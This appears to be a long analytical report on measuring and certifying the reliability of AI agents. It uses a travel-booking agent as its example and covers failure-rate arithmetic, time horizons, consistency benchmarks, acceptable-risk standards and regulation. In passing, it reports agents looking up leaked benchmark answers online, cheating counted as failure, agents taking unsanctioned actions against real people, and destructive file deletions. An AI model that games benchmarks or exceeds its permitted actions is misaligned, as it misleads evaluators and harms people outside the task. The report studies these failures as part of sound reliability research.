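A buyer who knows how often the travel agent fails on one job still has to work out what that means for a year of jobs. If the agent fails on each task with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in m tasks is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, 1,000 tasks have a 63 percent chance of including at least one failure.

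| Failure rate per task | 10 tasks | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A firm that wants a 95 percent chance of getting through 1,000 tasks without a failure needs an agent with a failure rate of about 1 in 19,500. A zero-failure test for that rate would take about 58,000 runs.

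The formula holds only if every customer faces the same risk. Suppose the agent misreads the calendar software at one firm in a hundred, fails on 10 percent of that firm's jobs, and never fails anywhere else. The average failure rate is still 0.1 percent. After 1,000 jobs at each firm, each affected firm has had about 100 failures and the others have had none. A firm chosen at random therefore has a 1 percent chance of at least one failure instead of 63 percent, although the vendor receives the same total number of complaints.

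Failure rates per hour can also mislead, because they rise when an agent works faster. If a job takes 20 minutes, a failure rate of 2 percent per job is 0.06 failures per hour. A new version that worked twice as fast and made the same mistakes would have twice the hourly rate, but the firm would have no more spoiled trips.

### Mistakes within a task

The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a single job. If a job has n steps, each step goes right with probability s, and one wrong step makes the whole job fail, then the job succeeds with probability sⁿ. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) reports that tasks in Toolathlon, a benchmark that covers 32 applications such as Gmail and Google Calendar, take about 20 rounds of tool calls on average. An agent that got 99 percent of steps right would complete only 82 percent of 20-step jobs. To complete 98 percent, it would need to get 99.9 percent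 of steps right.

Real agents can do better than this because they can repair some of their mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on a share e of its steps and repairs a share r of those mistakes in time, the probability of success is

[1 − e(1 − r)]ⁿ

If an agent makes mistakes on 1 percent of steps and repairs 90 percent of them, it completes a 20-step task 98 percent of the time. Multiplying the step accuracies without accounting for repairs would give 82 percent.

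Mistakes in some steps cannot be repaired. If two of the 20 steps are non-refundable payments, the failure rate rises from 2 to 3.7 percent, and those two steps account for more than half of the risk. A check that caught 90 percent of the payment mistakes would lower the failure rate about as much as making the other 18 steps perfect.

Mistakes also come in groups, since an agent that notes the wrong date may use it for the flight, the hotel and the itinerary. Suppose 1 percent of logged steps are wrong, but they occur in runs of four, each caused by one original mistake. Original mistakes then occur about once in 400 steps, so only about 5 percent of 20-step jobs contain one, compared with 18 percent if wrong steps were independent. Average step accuracy is therefore a poor basis for calculating how often whole jobs fail, and the vendor has to test whole jobs.

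### Time horizons and half-lives

METR's time horizons describe how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the agent on the same tasks. It then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50 percent. Task length is the time a person takes, so an agent may finish a "four-hour" task in 20 minutes.

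The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in 2025. It assumes a constant hazard rate, which means that every extra minute of task length has the same chance of defeating the agent. Success then declines with length as a radioactive substance decays with time, so the 50 percent horizon is a half-life. If H is that horizon, the probability of success on a task of length t is

2^(−t ÷ H)

An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This is the product rule for steps again, with a great many tiny steps. Solving for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability q gives

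t = H × ln(1 ÷ q) ÷ ln 2

The 80 percent horizon should therefore be about 1/3 as long as the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon about 1/69 as long.

METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 do not fit this prediction. On its original set of tasks, METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. From that, the half-life model predicts an 80 percent horizon of about 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate of 27 minutes. Both of METR's estimates are uncertain.

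One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An agent may fail a ten-minute task that needs an unusual idea but complete a six-hour task that is merely tedious. Averaging over such tasks gives a curve that falls earlier and more gradually than any curve with a single half-life. The hazard rate can also change during a session. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Microsoft's Bing Chat began to produce made-up facts and hostile replies in long conversations, after which Microsoft limited their length.

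The choice of curve matters much more at the success rates a buyer would want. The table compares the half-life model with a logistic curve that passes through both of METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Success rate | Half-life model | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |
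| 99.9% | 25 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

At 99 percent, the two curves' estimates differ by a factor of nearly 40. The logistic curve has the advantage of matching the 80 percent estimate, but it is hard to name an office task that takes a person seven seconds, let alone a tenth of a second. Neither curve was fitted to evidence about such short tasks, so nobody can infer a high-reliability horizon from a 50 percent one.

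Longer horizons do not solve this problem. When METR counted cheating as failure, its confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 percent horizon ran from 5 to 40 hours. Even if the half-life model were exactly right, that interval implies a 99 percent horizon between 4 and 35 minutes.

A vendor who wants to claim that an agent succeeds on 99 percent of two-hour jobs has to test it on two-hour jobs. At 95 percent confidence, that takes 299 different jobs without a failure. If 2 percent of the checks reject correct work, or the agent cannot do 2 percent of jobs however short they are, it will not score 99 percent at any job length.

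### Repeated attempts at the same task

A failure rate averaged over many tasks does not show whether an agent would succeed at the same task twice. τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the probability that k independent attempts at a task all succeed. If p is the agent's chance of success on a given task, its chance of k successes in a row is pᵏ, and pass^k is the average of pᵏ over all the tasks. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

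Two agents with the same 90 percent success rate can differ in consistency. An erratic agent has a 90 percent chance of success on every task, while a steady agent solves the same 90 percent of tasks every time and always fails the rest.

| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at a task | 90% | 90% |
| All of eight attempts at the same task (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |
| At least one of eight attempts (pass@8) | Almost 100% | 90% |
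| One attempt at each of eight different tasks, all successful | 43% | 43% |

The last row matters for a certificate because which agent is better depends on how a firm uses it. On a stream of new and varied jobs, both agents fail equally often. The steady agent is better for a firm that repeats the same job, such as booking a weekly trip to Lyon, provided the agent can do it. Its failures are also easier to manage, because the vendor can find the jobs it always fails and exclude them. The erratic agent is better when somebody can easily check the result and start again, as with a draft itinerary, but not when the first attempt buys a ticket.

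Raising an observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average, so testers do better to calculate the share of possible k-run sets that contain no failures. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs of a task, there are 45 ways to choose eight of those runs, and nine of them leave out the failure, so the estimate for pass^8 is 9 ÷ 45, or 20 percent. The estimate from one task is very rough, but the errors cancel out over many tasks.

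### How often outcomes are mixed

Real agents fall between the erratic agent and the steady one. Lee analysed published Toolathlon results for 22 models that had each attempted 108 tasks three times. There were 2,286 model-task pairs with exactly three runs.

| Result of three runs | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Three successes | 286 | 12.5% |
| Two successes | 248 | 10.8% |
| One success | 267 | 11.7% |
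| No successes | 1,485 | 65.0% |

The models succeeded in about 24 percent of all these runs. If every model had had a 24 percent chance of success on every task, only about 1 percent of cases would have shown three successes. The actual share was higher, so the models showed considerable consistency. But of the 801 cases in which a model succeeded at least once, 64 percent also included a failure.

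Lee argues that many agent failures come from unreliability rather than lack of ability. The data support a modest version of this claim, since 782 of the 5,237 failed runs (15 percent) were on tasks that the same model completed in another run. More attempts would raise that share, because a model that succeeds one time in ten will usually fail three times in a row. Three successes in a row are similarly weak evidence that a model is reliable, because a model that fails one time in ten has a 73 percent chance of achieving them.

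Lee also proposes an explanation for the mixed outcomes, based on the tools each run used. For each task, he lists the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs by other companies' models, and calls this list the canonical path. He then scores each run from 0 to 1 on how closely its tools match the list. When the same model both succeeded and failed at a task, its successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average. The difference was not statistically significant in the first half of the runs and became clear only towards the end. After using a tool that was not on the list, a model was 22.7 percentage points more likely to use another unlisted tool next.

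Lee concludes that agents drift gradually off course and that this drift causes the failures. Comparing runs of the same model on the same task rules out differences in ability and difficulty, but it does not separate drift from other things that vary between runs. An agent that misreads a file early on may use unusual tools later as a result, and the data would look much the same. The measure also ignores what the agent does with each tool, so it would not detect an agent that uses the right booking tools but buys tickets for the wrong day.

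Restarting runs that drift from the canonical path could help even if the drift does not cause failure. Lee estimates that if the third of runs that least match the path were restarted three-quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise by 8.8 percentage points. For the travel agent, a restart that late would often mean cancelling bookings first.

### Measuring four kinds of reliability

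Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency as one of four parts of reliability, along with robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with sound answer keys and on 165 questions from GAIA. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that have short factual answers but may require much web browsing, calculation and file reading.

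Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature to zero, since this setting controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The results still varied, because server load and the order of calculations can change tiny rounding errors, which can lead the model to choose a different word.

Consistency has three components with equal weight. The first, outcome consistency, is the average over all tasks of

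(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the agent did the same thing every time. The second component compares the actions in different runs, both how often the agent took each type of action and in what order. The third measures how much the cost and duration of the runs varied.

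The researchers measured robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its original accuracy, capping the ratio at 1. They had a language model reword each task five times with the abbreviations and typos of a hurried user, made some tool calls fail, and changed the format of dates and field names.

Predictability concerns whether an agent can tell when it has failed. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80 percent of the tasks it rates at 80. It discriminates well if it gives higher ratings to its successes than to its failures. An agent that rated every task at 70 and succeeded on 70 percent of them would be perfectly calibrated but would not discriminate at all, so a manager could not use its ratings to decide which bookings to check. The overall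 predictability score is based on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, which depends on both calibration and discrimination.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of runs in which the agent broke a rule and the average severity of those violations. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4 percent of its airline runs, with an average severity of 0.6, so its score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or about 0.96.

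Rabanser and colleagues define overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an average would hide the terrible damage an agent does 1 percent of the time if it behaves well the other 99 percent.

### Results for 15 models

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the researchers publish their scores, shows that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

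Consistency follows accuracy only loosely on the airline tasks. Claude 3 Haiku completed only 20.5 percent of them but has an outcome consistency of 0.76 in Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, mostly because it failed the same tasks every time. GPT-5.2 completed 60.3 percent and scored 0.80 for consistency in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.5 completed 79.5 percent and scored 0.83 in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

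These scores are easier to interpret as the share of tasks with mixed results, meaning that the agent succeeded on some runs and failed on others. With five runs, a mixed task scores either 0.36 or 0.04, so GPT-5.5's score of 0.83 means it had mixed results on between 18 and 27 percent of the airline tasks. Its GAIA score of 0.60, from Princeton's *Benchmark* page, means mixed results on roughly 42 to 63 percent of the questions. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists overall reliability of 0.89 on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA. The GAIA figure is more relevant to a buyer with open-ended work, because GAIA leaves the agent far more choice about how to proceed.

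Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. Agents chose similar types of action in each run but took them in different orders. The order matters little when the travel agent is looking up hotels and flights, but it matters a good deal if the agent pays before checking who is coming.

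Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but the tool-failure test may have been mild. It injected a fault into 20 percent of calls. In Rabanser and colleagues' code outline, the test program itself then retries the call up to three times, with success rates of 30, 50 and 70 percent. Only about a tenth of the faults would remain after three retries, so an agent would encounter a fault on roughly 2 percent of its calls.

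Rewording the request lowered accuracy more. On GAIA, the agents kept between 66 and 100 percent of their original accuracy, and the one with the highest overall reliability kept only 77 percent. Most leading models lost little on τ-bench, where even a misread request leads to one of a few possible actions. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may begin a completely different search.

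Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's, although nearly all the agents remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination, the ability to rate successes above failures, improved on τ-bench but stagnated or declined on GAIA. The most accurate agent on GAIA, which scored 79.2 percent, rated a success above a failure only 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An agent like this could not reliably decide which jobs to pass to a person.

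Safety improved most. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64 percent of its airline runs, ten times as often as GPT-5.5. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. GPT-4o judged whether the agents had broken a rule, and the researchers acknowledge that its judgments may be unreliable. Errors would matter most for the safest agents. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean runs, false alarms would account for most of GPT-5.5's recorded violations.

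### Is reliability really lagging?

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy is hard to assess from raw gains, because the two are measured on scales with no common unit. As a share of the possible improvement, reliability on τ-bench rose almost as much as accuracy between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points out of a possible 40 (48 percent), and reliability by 0.08 out of a possible 0.19 (42 percent). GAIA supports the claim better, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on it than their predecessors but no more reliable.

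Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but the Brier score they use for predictability still partly depends on it. An agent that always reports 95 percent confidence scores 0.55 if it succeeds half the time and 0.82 if it succeeds 80 percent of the time, although it is no better at telling which tasks it will fail. If anything, this strengthens their conclusion, since overall reliability rose only slightly even with this boost from higher accuracy.

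They also argue that capability alone does not yet make agents reliable. An agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from that, and two agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether anyone can foresee their failures. They acknowledge that consistency is not always desirable, because a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be of little use.

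In their post about the study, Rabanser and colleagues say they expect going from 90 to 99 percent reliability to be about as hard as going from 99 to 99.9 percent. Each further tenfold reduction in failures would then take about as long as the last. They do not expect agents to reach 100 percent reliability in about three years, as they would if the trend continued in a straight line. They present both this expectation and their findings as tentative.

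The outcome consistency scores have changed since the first draft. Four readers independently noticed that the original formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, even one with four successes and one failure. The 30 to 75 percent range in the first announcement was therefore effectively the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. With the corrected formula, the 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87 across both benchmarks.

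The researchers also found that agents could reach the answers to GAIA questions. The correct answer was in a file the agent could open, the paths of attached files included the benchmark's name, and copies of the answers were online, where some agents went straight to them. A separate fault made every task with a certain kind of spreadsheet fail. The researchers fixed these problems and blocked the known websites before publishing the final results.

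Both benchmarks are too small to certify an office agent, even if its tasks resembled theirs. An agent that succeeded at all 26 airline tasks could still have a failure rate of up to 11 percent at 95 percent confidence, and one that answered all 165 GAIA questions correctly could have a rate of up to 1.8 percent. Repeating each task five times hardly lowers these limits. The study also used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark, and the researchers warn that a different scaffold could give quite different results. The travel agent's vendor would have to measure consistency on its own product, using its own customers' travel requests.

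## How much error is acceptable

The buyer of the travel-booking agent could defend accepting one failed job in 50 on several grounds. The assistant who used to book the trips may have made as many mistakes, or the time saved may be worth more than the losses from spoiled trips. The buyer might instead limit each kind of harm separately, require every reasonable precaution, or ask the travelers whether they accept the risk. The same agent can meet one of these standards and fail another.

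### No worse than the person replaced

If the firm rejects the agent, a person will book the trips instead and will sometimes get them wrong. An agent that fails on 1.5 percent of jobs spoils fewer trips than an assistant who fails on 2 percent, so waiting for an agent that fails on 0.1 percent would leave the travellers worse off in the meantime. The firm can also make this comparison without estimating what a missed conference costs.

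The firm needs a failure rate for the assistant, and complaints will understate it because travellers put up with some mistakes and never notice others. To estimate the rate, the firm could have a second person recheck a random sample of old bookings, or it could mix requests with known answers into the assistant's ordinary work. Either way, the sample will probably be small, so the estimate will be imprecise. If 2 of 100 sampled trips are bad, the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 0.2 to 7 percent.

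Comparing two uncertain rates takes more data than testing one against a fixed limit. Suppose the agent fails on 1.5 percent of jobs and people fail on 2 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of showing that the agent is better, with a 5 percent risk of a false positive, the vendor would need about 8,500 graded jobs from the agent and as many from people. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify pilots' errors, and an office assistant's errors may be no easier to quantify.

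*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with professionals on work from 44 occupations. The tasks took a professional about seven hours on average. Experts compared the results blind, and rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the 2025 models tested, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6 percent of the time.

This figure is not an error rate, because a report may be the better of two and still contain a serious mistake, or be the worse and still be usable. The professionals had an average of 14 years' experience, so the baseline would be lower for a firm replacing a junior assistant. The experts rated 89 percent of the tasks as well specified. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42 percent of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. Matching professionals on the full prompts would therefore be weak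 evidence that an agent can handle a vague request such as "sort out the team's travel".

### Equal rates, different failures

An agent and a person with the same failure rate may fail in different ways. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested 20 agents on building financial spreadsheets. Among the 12 that used Claude or GPT models, 85 percent of the erroneous attempts came from misreading the task or poor professional judgment, and 13 percent from errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For the other eight agents, the shares were 52 and 47 percent. One agent repaid debt only from cash and left a credit line unused. A supervisor used to checking a junior colleague's formulas could easily miss a mistake like this because the spreadsheet looks complete and well made.

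Copies of one agent may also fail together. Suppose 1,000 firms each plan one trip a week. If each firm has its own human assistant, and the assistants fail independently on 2 percent of jobs, 11 to 29 trips will fail in most weeks. If all the firms use the same agent, an ambiguous date on a popular conference's website could spoil hundreds of trips at once. In the extreme case, all 1,000 trips would fail in two weeks out of 100 and none in the rest. The average is still 20 a week, but airlines and hotels can rebook 20 groups much more easily than 1,000. However, the vendor can correct the mistake for every customer with one repair, while 1,000 assistants have to learn about it separately.

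People may also demand more of a machine than of a person. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a judgment that the tolerable risk of being killed by an autonomous vehicle is a hundred times lower than the risk from human drivers. The same ratio would tighten the travel agent's limit from one job in 50 to one in 5,000. That limit seems excessive for a missing hotel room, but less so for leaked passport details.

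### Expected gains and losses

Under a second standard, the firm uses the agent if its expected benefit exceeds its expected loss. The expected loss per job is the probability of each kind of failure multiplied by its cost, summed over all kinds. Suppose the agent saves $30 of an employee's time on each job and can fail in three ways.

| Kind of failure | Share of jobs | Cost | Expected loss per job |
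|---|---|---|---|
| Small error, such as a missing seat reservation | 2% | $20 | $0.40 |
| Wrong payment | 0.1% | $2,000 | $2.00 |
| Disaster, such as an emptied bank account | 0.001% | $1,000,000 | $10.00 |
| Total | | | $12.40 |

The firm gains an average of $17.60 per job, so it should use the agent. About one failure in 2,100 is a disaster, but disasters account for four-fifths of the expected loss.

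This rule lets the firm compare agents that fail in different ways. A competing agent that made only small errors, on 5 percent of jobs, would have more than twice the failure rate but an expected loss of just $1. A buyer who compared failure rates alone would choose the worse agent.

The rarest failures matter most and are the hardest to measure. It takes about 300,000 runs without a disaster to show with 95 percent confidence that disasters occur on no more than 0.001 percent of jobs. After 3,000 such runs, the rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent, which would mean an expected loss of $1,000 per job from disasters alone. Even if the firm knew the other two rates exactly, it would need about 109,000 runs without a disaster to be confident of breaking even, and until then its decision would depend on a guess about the disaster rate.

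An average also leaves out the risk of ruin. A small firm with 100 jobs a year would gain an average of $1,760 annually, but each year it would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a million dollars. A large company could absorb that loss, but the small firm might close. The safety score from Rabanser and colleagues would give such a disaster too little weight, because it counts the worst violation only four times as heavily as the mildest, while a disaster in the travel example costs 50,000 times as much as a small error.

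### Limiting the loss

The firm can reduce the expected loss by making failures cheaper, even if they remain just as frequent. If one failure costs L and the firm will tolerate an expected loss of B per job from failures of that kind, the number of failure-free runs it needs at 95 percent confidence is about

n = 3 × L ÷ B

For a loss of $1 million and a tolerance of $10, the test requires 300,000 runs. If the bank enforces a $5,000 limit on the agent's total spending per job, the worst loss from payments is $5,000, and the same tolerance requires only 1,500 runs. The limit reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of 200 without making the agent any more reliable.

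The firm could also make more of the agent's actions reversible. Suppose the agent holds each booking for a day before paying, and a manager catches nine out of ten wrong ones at a cost of $50 each. The average cost of a mistaken booking falls from $2,000 to $245.

| Kind of failure | No protection | Spending cap | Spending cap and one-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small error | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
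| Wrong payment | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.25 |
| Disaster | $10.00 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Expected loss per job | $12.40 | $2.45 | $0.70 |

These savings depend on the cap working even when the agent fails, so it has to limit total spending and be outside the agent's control. The cap also does not prevent disasters that involve no payment. An agent can cause a large loss by emailing a client's confidential plans to a hotel, and Bloomfield and Rushby give the loss of secret information as an example of irreversible harm.

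*Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that a chatbot's user can notice bad advice and discard it before anything changes, but an irreversible action early in an agent's task can limit every later correction.

### A ceiling for each kind of harm

Under the expected-loss rule, enough saved time can make up for any disaster. A fixed limit on the failure rate in each severity class, as in aviation, rules out that trade. For example, a regulator might allow small errors on 5 percent of jobs, wrong payments on 0.2 percent and disasters on one job in a million. Without a spending cap, the travel agent would meet the first two limits but cause disasters at ten times the allowed rate, even though it saves the firm money on average.

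Fixed ceilings prevent harm to some people from being justified by convenience to others, but they ignore what would happen if the agent were banned. If human assistants caused disasters on one job in 10,000, a ceiling of one in a million would ban an agent ten times safer than them. A limit per job also ignores the number of jobs. At one disaster in a million jobs, a vendor whose agents do ten million jobs a year would still cause about ten disasters annually. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that even minor risks can become intolerable when repeated on a vast scale, and they regard comparing many small harms with a few large ones as a value judgment.

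Ceilings also require a way to sort failures by severity, and researchers have proposed several. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a study of AI judges for long computer tasks, groups mistakes by their effects and by the usual way to recover from them.

| Type | Meaning | Usual recovery | Example for the travel agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical mistake | The agent does not achieve the main goal | Repeat the task | It books no flights |
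| Bad side effect | The agent achieves the goal but creates a cost or risk that nobody asked for | Undo an outside action, often with other people's help | It emails passport numbers to the whole office |
| Misunderstanding | The agent misreads a detail without causing outside harm | Make a short correction | It gives the itinerary in the wrong format |

These types do not rank failures by how much harm they do. If the agent books nothing and the manager notices the same day, the "critical" mistake may waste an hour, while the side effect could harm employees for years. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates severity by how widely the harm could spread, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting, and whether someone could detect the problem in time. Those criteria are closer to what we need to set a ceiling, but the paper describes its ratings as illustrative and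 not empirically validated.

Partial credit is also a poor measure of severity. *AutoBuddy* (2026) tested agents in a simulated workplace, where 1,351 of 2,483 failed tasks earned some credit. In collaboration tasks, 20.7 percent of the errors involved the wrong target, such as a reply on the wrong channel. An agent could do nearly everything right and still send a confidential answer to the wrong people.

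Patwardhan and colleagues measured severity more directly by asking other experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. About 3 percent of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category for harmful or dangerously wrong work, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In about 26 percent, the expert judged the work unfit for use, and in nearly half, acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In the remaining 23 percent, the expert thought GPT-5 had done better.

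These are shares of the work that lost, not of all GPT-5's work. GPT-5 beat the professional 39 percent of the time in the paper's cost analysis, so at most 61 percent of its work lost, and at most about 1.8 percent of all its work was catastrophic by these ratings. A professional's work cost $361 per task on average, and GPT-5's cost less than a dollar. Using all of GPT-5's work unchecked would save about $360 per task, but if 1.8 percent of tasks led to catastrophes costing an average of $20,000, the losses would cancel the saving.

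Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates leave out catastrophic mistakes and the possibility that the human work was also unsatisfactory. They report no severity ratings for the professionals' work, so nobody can tell from the study whether people would have done better than 1.8 percent.

Collections of real incidents cannot fill this gap because they don't give failure rates. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) classifies reported failures of coding agents and finds that 40.4 percent involved broken constraints and 24.5 percent involved destructive operations, such as deleting needed files. The severe classes are probably overrepresented because people are more likely to report a deleted database than a badly named file.

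### Reasonable precautions

The duty to make risk as low as reasonably practicable would require cheap precautions even from a vendor that met every ceiling. In the travel example, the spending cap reduces the expected loss by $9.95 per job. If one job in 50 needs a five-minute approval from someone who earns $40 an hour, the cap costs about 7 cents per job, so the vendor could not justify omitting it.

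Refundable tickets are harder to justify. If they added $15 to the price of each job and prevented the same $1.75 of loss as the one-day hold, they would cost more than eight times what they saved. A firm could reasonably refuse them, although a regulator might not agree that eight times is "grossly" disproportionate.

If this were the only standard, a dangerous agent could pass as long as its vendor had taken every affordable precaution, so British regulators combined it with upper limits on risk. Applying it also requires knowing which precautions exist, and the vendor usually knows much more about this than the buyer or an inspector. Its main advantage for AI agents is that an inspector can check for a missing spending cap without running 300,000 tests.

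### Consent and third parties

A manager who books her own trip through the agent can decide for herself whether to risk a spoiled journey to save half an hour. If she knows the failure rate and has another way to book, there seems to be little reason for a regulator to stop her. The same failure rate might be unacceptable to a colleague who has no other way home if the booking fails.

But delegation also exposes people who did not choose it. The manager saves time but puts her colleagues' passport details at risk. Agents in AISI's tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, who gained nothing and had no say. Bloomfield and Rushby write that whether a risk is tolerable is a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits.

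Harm to third parties also distorts the firm's calculation. If the $1 million disaster is instead a leak of clients' data, and the clients bear the whole cost, the firm's own expected loss is only $2.40 per job. It would therefore gain by delegating a job that saves it $5, even though the expected loss to everyone is $12.40. Making the firm or the vendor compensate the clients would correct the calculation, but it would not undo the leak.

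Requiring consent from everyone who might be harmed would not work either, because any one of them could veto the agent. The same rule would let a single colleague stop the firm from employing a human assistant, who might also send an email to the wrong address.

For office agents, it seems sensible to let firms weigh expected gains against losses they bear themselves, but to set fixed ceilings on serious harm to outsiders. Firms should have to take cheap precautions in both cases. The human failure rate would then mainly be useful for checking whether a proposed ceiling was far too strict or too lax.

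### Who sets the number now

The EU AI Act's rule on accuracy, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but specifies no failure rate. The systems' instructions for use must declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics. The Commission's *Recital 74* adds that the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A provider could declare a failure rate of 2 percent, but neither text settles whether that is good enough.

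According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the rule applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law. An agent that only books business trips would probably not count as high-risk.

The technical standards meant to support the Act do not yet supply the missing number. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and includes property damage only where that damage can affect one of these, so it would not normally cover a $2,000 payment for the wrong flight.

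A separate standard on accuracy is at a much earlier stage. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list that Luxembourg's standards authorities published in July, includes draft standards from the same series on logging, transparency and human oversight, but none on accuracy. DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for the accuracy part on its project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the planned contents as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. Such a standard is unlikely to set one failure rate for all sectors.

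The best-known US guidance is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Levy and Perl find that neither it nor any other major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. They also note that Congress had passed no binding federal AI law by early 2026. A US firm that delegates office work to an agent therefore has to agree on an acceptable failure rate with its vendor.

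Private certification may not involve a failure rate either. Portail Qualité lists ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify those systems. A management system is an organisation's policies and procedures, so a vendor could be certified without anyone measuring how often its travel agent fails. ISO/IEC 42007, which gives guidance on developing schemes to assess AI systems themselves, was still in preparation in July 2026.

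An insurer doesn't have to declare any failure rate acceptable, because it can charge more for a worse agent. If disasters cost $10 per job on average, an insurer that adds 50% for expenses and profit would charge $15. The small firm could pay this and still come out ahead without risking ruin. If disasters were ten times as frequent, the premium would be $150, and no firm would pay that to save $30 of an employee's time. The premium would therefore act much like a limit on the failure rate. But the insurer would still have to estimate the disaster rate, and would need the same 300,000 runs as the vendor unless it capped its payouts.

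## Methods proposed for certifying agents

Once a buyer, regulator or insurer has chosen an acceptable failure rate, someone has to show that the agent meets it. The zero-failure test can show this for the travel agent's limit of one failure in 50 jobs, but stricter limits require a large number of graded jobs. Researchers have proposed methods intended to give tighter bounds from the same data, or fewer failures from the same models. These methods certify different things, and few certify how often whole jobs fail.

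### A public limit and a statistical tool

Once a public authority has set the limit and the domain of use, Levy and Perl want the developer to apply RoMA, a tool that measures how a neural network classifier reacts to small random changes to its inputs. RoMA works without access to the network's internals.

RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. The network gives each copy a confidence score for every class, and RoMA records the highest score given to any wrong class. It then fits a normal distribution to these recorded scores and calculates how often a wrong class would score above a set threshold.

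The fitted curve lets RoMA estimate probabilities far too small to observe. Suppose the recorded scores average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.5. In a thousand copies, no score may come near 0.5. A normal distribution gives a probability of about 1 in a billion of exceeding 0.5, which is six standard deviations above the average. A Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has somewhat heavier tails, would give roughly 1 in 40,000 with the same average and standard deviation.

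RoMA therefore checks whether the scores look normally distributed and tries to rescale them if they do not. But a check on a few hundred scores can easily miss a departure from normality in the far tails. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee fails without normality, and that scores from language models often fail the check when the input contains random typing errors. The developer must then either narrow the domain or count every possible case, and counting every case is impractical for large networks.

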